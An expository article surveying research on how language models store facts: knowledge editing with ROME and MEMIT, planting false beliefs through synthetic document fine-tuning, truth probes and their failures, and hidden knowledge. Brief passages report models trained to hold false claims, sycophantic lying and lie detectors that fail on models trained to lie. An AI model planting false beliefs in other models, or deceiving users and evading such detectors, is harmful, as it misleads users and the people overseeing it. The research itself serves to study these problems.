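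Holmov and colleagues suspected that the old fact was still in the model and that the edit only kept the model from outputting it. They tested this with a mask, a grid that gives each weight in the edited matrix a one to keep it or a zero to remove it.

Researchers trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits and tested it on 1,700 others. They did the same for MEMIT, with 1,000 edits for training and 1,000 for testing. Training favoured a mask that made the model prefer the old answer again, removed few weights, and kept the model's output close to the unedited model's. If each edit had overwritten its own fact in its own way, one mask should not have worked for all the training edits, let alone for edits it was not trained on.

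| | Weights removed from the edited layer | Training edits reversed | New edits reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

An edit counts as reversed if the model gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one. Before masking, the edited models did so at most 7.2% of the time. The ROME masks also worked on kinds of relation not in the training set, reversing 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama.

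This is strong evidence that the old facts survive. The mask has no information about a fact that is new to it, such as what Marie Curie discovered. If removing some weights makes the model rank "radium" above "krypton" again, the link to radium must still be somewhere in the network.

Holmov and colleagues then measured how much each layer contributed to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution rose about 35-fold, from 0.13 to 4.55. Attention in the following layers strongly boosted the new answer, while the later MLP layers behaved much as they had before the edit. Llama showed a similar boost several layers later. In both models, the mask removed the boost. Applying the mask while ROME was making its edits cut the success rate from 98% to 38%. The researchers conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts, rather than overwriting them, by drawing excessive attention to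 the new ones.

The first half of that conclusion is more secure than the second. ROME changes one layer, and Hase and colleagues had already found signs of facts in many layers, so a single edit was unlikely to erase every trace. The proposed mechanism is less certain because 38% of edits still succeeded with the mask in place. Another method, removing the 30% of weights that an edit had changed most, reversed over 90% of edits, although it requires knowing the original weights. Holmov and colleagues also argue that suppression explains why edits don't carry over to related facts. This is plausible, but they did not test it on questions about related facts.

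Large numbers of edits can do damage that the usual tests miss. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and editing method. In three combinations, the model's score on the exam-style test MMLU fell to the level of guessing, even though all the edits succeeded.

MEMIT did much less harm to Qwen 2.5, lowering its MMLU score from 62.8% to 60.5%. But when Anand gave the model a correct, an outdated and a misleading document about facts that nobody had edited, the edits lowered its accuracy on those facts from 59% to 45%. A cautious form of fine-tuning left the MMLU score unchanged but still reduced this accuracy to 47%. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no effect on a related measure of how well the model weighed documents against its memory. So editing some facts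 can change how a model handles others, whether or not the method targets a particular location.

### How deeply a model believes a new claim

If direct editing leaves the old fact in place, another kind of training might change more. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making Llama 3.3 70B accept a false claim:

- They told the model the claim in its prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions.
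- They edited the weights directly with AlphaEdit, a more recent method of the same type as ROME and MEMIT.
- They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model further on many generated documents that all take the claim to be true. They generated 40,000 documents for each claim, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages.

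They chose 24 claims of four kinds, which differ in how much the model already knows that contradicts them:

| Kind of claim | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Earlier events that are false but conceivable | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
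| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Slocum and colleagues used three sets of tests to measure what they call belief depth. Another false claim they tested was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

The first set tests generality, meaning whether the model uses the claim when a question doesn't mention it. The tasks were to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, except that models used egregious claims less often in practical tasks. Direct editing did badly, often planting one consequence of the claim without the rest.

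The second set of tests measured robustness. The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly defended it, sometimes with details from the invented documents. Having a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for longer did not consistently weaken the belief, but the test only went up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning.

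The third set compares the model's activations for the false claim with those for true statements. A standard probe classified most of the false claims as true, whether the researchers had used prompting or synthetic documents. A stricter probe, trained to separate planted falsehoods from truths, classified most of them as false. It missed all the claims about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events, but only when the researchers had planted them with synthetic documents.

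Synthetic documents probably work better because they change much more than one link between a subject and an answer. They describe a world in which the claim is true, with causes, evidence and consequences. For direct editing, the researchers had to break the same story into single sentences. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model's old knowledge is still available when it is told to doubt what it has read. Training on varied documents also gave better generalisation than training on paraphrases of one description, which matches Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model learns a fact in a usable form from varied text. But the generality tests may overstate how well the method generalises, because the documents can state some of the consequences that the model would otherwise have to infer.

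The method had trouble with blatantly false claims. A model trained to believe in inverse cube gravity used that law in physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so it had learned the new law without losing the old one. This is probably because the model's training data included a great deal about orbits and falling objects that conflicts with the claim, but little that conflicts with the claim about a golfer's decision.

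These results support the view that models pass on what people say, within limits. When the training documents agree, a model can learn to treat a plausible falsehood much like a fact. Implausible falsehoods are harder to teach it because they conflict with what it has already learned.

Further training can also make a model more likely to believe claims in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by its claim in a marked part of the prompt. They then used that part of the prompt for claims the model had not been trained on. On simple questions, the original model used the claim as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt, in 9% of answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. When challenged, the model still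 held the claims less firmly than separate models that were each trained on documents about a single claim. But those separate models became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river.

### When the model finds nothing

An ordinary model's activations carry some information about whether it can recall facts about a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) found this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation vector into a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

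Across all four types, one feature was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, which is also where the model gathers information about the subject in the first step of retrieval.

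The researchers then changed these features to see whether they affected the answers. When they added the unknown-name feature, the chat version of the smaller Gemma model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature's direction from the weights, the model declined much less often. The known-name feature had a smaller effect on refusals overall, but adding it could produce a hallucination. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when they added the feature.

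The unknown-name feature works partly by disrupting the third step of retrieval, where it weakens the attention that normally extracts facts from the subject's vector. The interventions were large, about twice the length of the vector they changed, and had weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. They show that the features can control whether the model answers, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

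Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, although the chat model learned to decline during post-training. Post-training therefore seems to have used a signal that next-token training had already produced. Schulman's argument for teaching models when to abstain depends on a signal of this kind.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism that Anthropic's researchers found in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, summarises the result: the model declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that many hallucinations happen when these features suppress the refusal wrongly, which they can do if a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the fact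 in question. The model then produces the most probable continuation, which is a plausible answer of the right type, such as a date or a city.

A model can also recognise a name and still have the wrong fact stored. The forum post reports that Gemma 2 2B, when prompted in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

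## Do models tell true from false internally?

The signals that Ferrando and colleagues found don't show whether a model can tell true statements from false ones, since a model can recognise the name "Eiffel Tower" and still place the tower in Dubai. Researchers have also looked in the activations for a distinction between true and false statements. If models make this distinction internally, a model that gives a false answer may still have the right one. It would also be hard to maintain, as Farrell and colleagues do, that models have no conception of truth and falsity.

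### Building a truth probe

The usual tool is a probe. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a simple way to build one:

1. Write many short statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and label each as true or false.
2. Run each statement through the model and save one activation vector. It usually comes from a middle layer at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole statement.
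3. Average the vectors of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻), and subtract to get a direction, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.
4. Score a new statement with vector x as p(x) = σ(θ · x), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with true statements averaging (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). Then θ is (2, 0). A new statement at (0.5, 4) scores σ(1) = 0.73, and one at (−1, 4) scores σ(−2) = 0.12. The second number, which might reflect the topic, doesn't affect the score.

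If the probe classifies new statements correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with truth. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations along θ, as with the Othello board. The direction may also track something other than truth, such as how often people write a statement.

### Probes without labels

Labels come from people, so a probe trained on them may inherit people's mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

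Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then looks for a probe whose scores p⁺ and p⁻ for the two texts minimise

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

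Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by adding questions with wrong answers to the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed at about 83%. This was early evidence that a model's output can get worse without the information in its activations getting worse.

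Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies the loss perfectly, which undermines the argument that few features other than truth would. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then (h − h)² = 0. The second is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. A probe that tracks whether the number of letters is even therefore does as well on the loss as one that tracks truth, and which feature the probe finds depends on which is most prominent in the activations.

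They then made other features stand out. In a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them instead identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion.

I think this is a decisive objection to the original argument for the method. It is a weaker objection to probes trained with labels, because the labels specify which feature to find. But the Alice result raises a problem for any probe. A model that can write in the voices of many people has to represent what those people think, so a probe may find one of their opinions instead of what the model itself treats as true.

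### Truth, or something that goes with it

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Burns and colleagues' method and another that used labels, and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways. For instance, probes trained with labels could fail on statements containing the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to work even if models have beliefs. In the journal version, they reject several arguments that models can't have beliefs and treat the question as empirical.

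Marks and Tegmark's experiments help explain why probes can fail on statements containing "not". A probe trained only on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" might learn that Paris and France go together, which would give the wrong answer for "The city of Paris is not in France". Probes trained on statements together with their opposites generalised better. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were then more than 95% accurate at classifying statements about the meanings of Spanish words in the two larger Llama 2 models.

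The same pairs of statements show that the probes detect more than whether text is likely. The largest Llama 2 model tended to assign higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones when the statements were plain claims about cities (a correlation of 0.85 between probability and truth). For the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because the most probable continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on data like this.

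Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use the direction. They gave a model some statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one to label, and shifted the activations for the new statement along that direction. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means the shift changed nothing and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the simple difference of averages scored 0.85. A direction fitted by logistic regression, another standard way to build a probe, scored only 0.33, although it classified statements about as well. So a probe can classify statements accurately even if shifting activations along its direction has a much weaker effect on the model's output.

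Puzzlingly, a direction trained on likely and unlikely text still scored 0.70, even though it was bad at recognising truth. The task also asked the model to judge statements, so the result shows that the model uses the direction for judging but not whether it uses it when writing freely.

The experiments suggest that something in a model corresponds to the difference between true and false statements, but they don't show that it represents truth itself. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements and accept that they can't separate "true" from "commonly believed". This distinction matters to the view that models pass on what people say.

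### Why predicting text could produce a truth signal

The training loss has no term for truth, so a truth direction needs some other explanation. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that it arises because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. A text that says the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second. This idea is close to the persona hypothesis that models learn to represent truthful and untruthful writers.

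The evidence comes from news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly did or didn't happen. About 2.1% of mentions were of events that didn't happen, and two such mentions appeared in the same article about twice as often as they would by chance. This is weak support for the idea that falsehoods cluster, because an accurate article can report that an event didn't happen, so the result shows only that denials cluster.

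The more useful part of the paper is a toy version small enough to take apart. Each training example has four tokens, a subject and an answer followed by another subject and answer:

| | Subject | Answer | Subject | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True example | Capital of France | Paris | Churchill's nationality | British |
| False example | Capital of France | Rome | Churchill's nationality | Peruvian |

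In a share ρ of the examples, both answers are right. In the rest, both are random. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are a great many possible answers. A model that ignores the first answer does best by always giving "British" a probability of about 80%. A model that checks the first answer can give "British" nearly 100% after "Paris" and spread its bets after "Rome". On average, checking lowers the loss on the last token by

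H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is 0.50 for ρ = 0.8. It peaks at 0.69 when half the examples are false, and is only 0.06 when 1% are.

The network that learns this has one attention layer and no MLP layers. At the second subject, attention combines what the first subject and the first answer contribute. Each subject contributes its right answer minus itself, and each answer contributes the subject it belongs to minus itself. Leaving out constants and writing "France" for the vector of "capital of France", the sums are

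- after "Paris": (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0
- after "Rome": (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome), which doesn't cancel

A normalisation step then rescales the vector to a fixed length. If the first pair has cancelled, the signal for "British" makes up more of that length and the prediction is confident. Otherwise, what remains of the pair takes up some of the length and the prediction is less confident. Only after this step can a linear probe separate true examples from false ones.

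In a version where all the weights could change and 1% of examples were false, the network memorised the right answers within about 1,000 batches and predicted them even in false examples. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network began to give the right answer a lower probability after a false statement. The signal still emerged when only 0.1% of examples were false, but not when none were. Small transformers trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences also memorised first and separated true from false later.

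Ravfogel and colleagues don't expect the same mechanism in a full-sized model, but they found some of the behaviour it predicts. Llama 3 8B gave the right answer about 4.6 times as much probability when a fact followed two true sentences as when it followed two false ones. After false sentences, shifting the activations towards the average for true statements tended to raise the right answer's probability.

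This is a concrete way that prediction could be more than imitation, since a model can come to track truth because doing so helps it predict text. But in the toy version, "true" means the answer that most often follows a subject in training. If most writers in the training data said that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, the same mechanism would mark that as true. The model would be tracking what is usually said, which matches the truth only where most writers are right.

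### One direction or many

Some earlier experiments had found a truth direction that worked across many topics, while others had found probes that failed outside the data they were trained on. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both can be right because a model has several truth directions, some general and some specific. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They also used two unusual kinds of lying:

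- In sycophantic lying, the model changes its earlier answer to match that of a user who claims to be an expert.
- In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks for statements from a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the expectation and counts as the lie.

A probe's score is how often it ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on, and probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. Those probes scored about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored 0.28 on ordinary statements. This is below 0.5 because the probe had picked up literal truth and was ranking statements backwards.

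A single probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each of them, so the failures of probes trained on only one kind don't prove that no general direction exists. Such a probe may pick up a mixture of general and specific directions, and the specific part causes errors on other kinds of data. After removing the general directions from the activations, Ying and colleagues could still find others that worked for one kind of data and were close to useless for the rest.

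Post-training seems to change this arrangement. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 at detecting sycophantic lying in the base model but 0.62 in the chat model. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. I'm not sure that all these cases are lies. A model that changes its answer when someone with a PhD disagrees may have revised its estimate, in which case a truth probe would have no lie to detect.

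The general direction was also of little use for steering the model's answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, shifting activations along specific directions slightly favoured correct answers to factual questions over wrong ones, while shifting them along the general direction slightly favoured wrong ones. Both shifts mostly changed how confident the model was in answers it already preferred. A signal can therefore be easy to read from the activations without determining the answer.

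Models' lies are hard to detect in practice because a new kind of lie may look different from those in the detector's training data. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested several lie detectors and found that they worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities got much worse when the researchers had trained the model to lie. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) criticises the assumptions behind existing probes and proposes one that sorts statements into more than two classes.

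### What changes when a model plays Darwin

A model playing Charles Darwin will write that light travels through the luminiferous aether, as physicists of the time believed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the model's activations represent such claims as true. They used 15 characters, ten of them historical figures. For each, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

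They put the models into character by prompting, by giving biographical examples, by fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, and by a more thorough method called Open Character Training. This trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions written in character. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious more broadly. They set the probe's scale so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also challenged the models' false claims and asked questions whose answers depended on them. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

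| | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The misaligned models faced different statements, and the 0.28 is for those that denied or endorsed historical atrocities.)

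Prompting made the model identify as the character every time, and fine-tuning did so 98% of the time, but neither changed its internal representation much. When challenged, the fine-tuned model often withdrew the claim while staying in character. This fits Yudkowsky's comparison with an actress and the idea in *Simulators* that one model can produce many characters. A false statement made in character is poor evidence of what the model represents as true.

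Open Character Training, which is more intensive, had a larger effect. It also made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. As with Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents, training can change both what a probe classifies as true and what the model outputs.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe readings need careful interpretation, because a probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. After ordinary fine-tuning, the old errors averaged 0.43 on the scale, but training had moved them by only 0.05. They apparently scored well above the average falsehood before training, perhaps because they are plausible and appear in many older texts as fact. The probe scores did have some connection with behaviour, as the model defended about 27% of claims that scored one standard deviation above the average, compared with 7%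 of those that scored one below.

### Answers a model never gives

If activations can stay accurate while the output is false, a model may know more than its answers reveal. To measure this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

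The score can come from the output, such as the probability that the model writes the answer or calls it true when asked. It can also come from a probe on the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher K than any score based on the output.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B's answers included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put the right answer higher in three pairs, because "BMW" was far ahead with 0.76. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, although the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

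Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions, the probe's K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score from the output. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The researchers trained the probe on labelled questions, so part of its advantage could come from learning what right answers look like in general. They kept the test facts out of its training and compared answers to the same question, which makes this less likely to explain the whole gap. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the right answer had always been among them, accuracy would have reached 32.0%.

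Hidden knowledge, where a model holds the right answer internally but gives a wrong one, is hard to reconcile with the view that models only pass on what people say. It also limits what reinforcement learning can do, because a correct answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts will almost never be rewarded.

### Recognition comes first and lasts longer

In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, asking a model whether an answer was right always worked better than the other scores based on its output, and it requires no probe. This is an example of the generation–verification gap. A model could give the right answer a probability of 5%, one wrong answer 10% and hundreds of others a fraction of a percent each. Greedy decoding would then always produce the 10% answer, but the right one would still rank above nearly every alternative in a direct comparison.

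Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, followed this gap through training. They taught 150 invented facts to eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using ten differently worded sentences for each fact. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The training contained no questions. The researchers then tested whether each model could produce the answer, accept it when asked, and reject a wrong one.

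All eight models learned to recognise the answers before they could produce them. The gap usually closed with more training, although the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The gap did not show in the training loss, which could fall steadily while it opened and closed. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while recognition declined slowly and stabilised at a higher level.

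One would expect this order from Kalai and colleagues' theorem about writing and judging. It doesn't weaken their argument about facts missing from the training data, because a model can't recognise a stranger's correct birthday if nothing in that data mentioned it.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. For basketball games played around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, and more reasoning effort didn't noticeably improve this. When given a score to judge, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it judges a right and a wrong score for the same game separately, and the two judgements are independent, it will accept only the right one with a probability of 0.80 × 0.88, or 70%, and only the wrong one with a probability of 0.20 × 0.12, or 2%. Otherwise, it will accept both or neither.

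Davidson and colleagues then changed the answers to the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. When asked to produce an answer, the models gave the new one, but when asked about the old answer, they still accepted it as well as the new one. The training text had never called the old answer false, and news reports about a company's new chief executive rarely do so either. A developer who checks an update only by asking for the answer would miss that the model still confirms the old one when a user suggests it.

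## When the training text disagrees, does the truth win?

Web text contains many contradictions like the one between the old and new answers in Davidson and colleagues' experiment, and often one side is wrong. As in the 70/30 example, a model that fits its text perfectly gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the answers in that text.

The true answer could still win in two ways, which are easy to confuse in experiments. A model might give it more probability than its frequency in the text suggests, perhaps because true statements are easier to predict. Or the true answer might be the most common single answer because the wrong answers differ from each other, in which case greedy decoding will pick it.

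### The same problem solved twice

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, such as factoring an expression or solving an equation. Each problem appeared with one correct and one wrong solution. The errors were random in one version of the text, while in another every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

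The usual test compares the probability of the right solution with that of a single wrong one, which exaggerates any preference for the truth. Suppose a wrong solution could take ten forms, and the model hasn't memorised which of them it saw. If it only copies the frequencies in the text, it gives the right solution 50% and each wrong form 5%. The right solution then wins by ten to one, although the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov instead adds up every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

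corrected share = P(right) / [P(right) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)]

A model that copies the frequencies scores 50%, however many forms the errors can take.

| Parameters | Random errors, against the one wrong solution in the text | Random errors, corrected share | One false rule, corrected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
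| 86 million | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model preferred the right solution to random errors, but by 9 points over the neutral value instead of nearly 28. Smaller models assign some probability to solutions that never appeared in the text, so their low figures don't mean that they preferred errors. Even when Krestnikov trained the smallest one on similar problems with no errors, its corrected share was only 64.1%. On a second, differently built set of texts, the share was above 50% from 12 million parameters upwards and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

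The models showed no preference for the truth at any size when the false solutions followed a single rule. The figures are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. Training that lowers the loss also finds shorter ways to encode the text. A model has to memorise random errors one by one, while it can store a false rule once and apply it everywhere, as it can the true rule. If this is the cause, the truth should do better against false systems that take more information to store. Two experiments failed to show this:

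- In the first, each wrong solution followed one of several false rules, chosen at random. When the number of rules rose from one to two, the right solution beat a single wrong one in 79% of comparisons instead of 47%. The corrected share hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%.
- The second used one false rule that added an error from a stored table to the result of a multiplication. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the right solution's share against the one wrong solution in the text rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. The corrected share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

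In both cases, the apparent gain came from the model spreading its probability over a larger number of wrong solutions. Despite the paper's title, Krestnikov now treats compression as an interpretation that the experiments did not confirm.

Spreading errors across different wrong answers still affects what a user sees. With greedy decoding, the largest models solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors, but 35.5% after training on a false rule. The 12-million-parameter models had a similar gap, although there was no sign of a preference for the truth in their corrected share. If the wrong answers split the remaining probability, the right answer can be the most likely one with well under half of the total.

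### Better than the players it copied

Chess gives a clearer case of this. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter transformers to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. They limited each model's training games to players below a certain rating, then rated the model by having it play 300 games against a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001 (almost greedy decoding), the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1000 would score about 5% of the points against one rated 1500.

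The low temperature is essential. Suppose k players are equally likely to have made any given move in the training games. A model that fits the games perfectly plays each move with the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected result R in any position is also an average:

R(model) = (1/k) Σ R(playerᵢ) ≤ R(best player)

At a temperature of 1, such a model therefore can't beat the best player it learned from. At a low temperature, it plays the move with the most support, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. The best move can win that vote if the players make different mistakes, but not if most of them make the same one.

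Low temperature seems to help mostly by avoiding occasional blunders. At low temperature, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 chose the chess program's favourite move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' errors are less diverse. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied less in its training games than in the other two sets. With only three models, this explanation is plausible but not established. The researchers also stress that the effect is "just denoising of errors" and is not evidence that a model can find something no player would.

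Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways for a model to surpass its sources, and tested them by training models on text by simulated writers about invented facts:

- Denoising is the mechanism in the chess experiment. With 100 writers who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, greedy decoding gave over 80% accuracy. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to the writers' own.
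- Selection means drawing on whoever knows the subject. When writers mostly kept to facts they knew, a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy even if each writer knew only 1% of all the facts, provided there were enough writers.
- Generalisation means combining facts that no single writer had put together. A model might learn who founded a company from one writer and where the founder was born from another. Models got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts, and over 60% when they wrote out the intermediate step.

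Unlike denoising, selection could explain how a model rejects a popular misconception. Suppose 90% of people believe a myth, but the other 10% write about it 20 times as often. That 10% then produces 200 statements for every 90 from believers, so 69% of the statements are right. However, the experiment on selection gave each writer random errors, so it doesn't directly test what happens when most writers make the same error.

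### Writers who tend to be right

A model could also do better than counting statements by learning that some writers are generally right. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes this idea, called the persona hypothesis, to explain why models can tell true from false without labels. Truthful writers share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model that represents them as a group can predict that a member will also be right about something new.

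If so, training a model to give true answers on some subjects should make it more truthful on others. Joshi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Alpaca, an early chat model, on 80% of TruthfulQA and testing it on the rest, as well as on a separate set of questions about misconceptions. These are the shares of truthful answers:

| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
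| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers to TruthfulQA | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers to TruthfulQA | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| Web search questions (MS MARCO) | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help a model answer a question about climate, so the model must have learned something more general. The trivia and search questions did not produce the same gain, which suggests that practice at answering questions doesn't explain it. But "No" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could learn that too. On the other misconceptions, the gain from true answers was 5 points with a margin of error of over 10, so only the harm from false answers is clear there.

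An arithmetic experiment tested whether this depends on how truth is distributed among writers. Each of four made-up operators had a true meaning and a false one. If these were addition and subtraction, for example, combining 3 and 2 gave 5 or 1. Every equation in the training text began with a symbol for its writer. In one version, two writers were usually right about all four operators and a third was usually wrong about all four. In the other, each writer was reliable on only two operators, with little overlap, so no writer was truthful in general.

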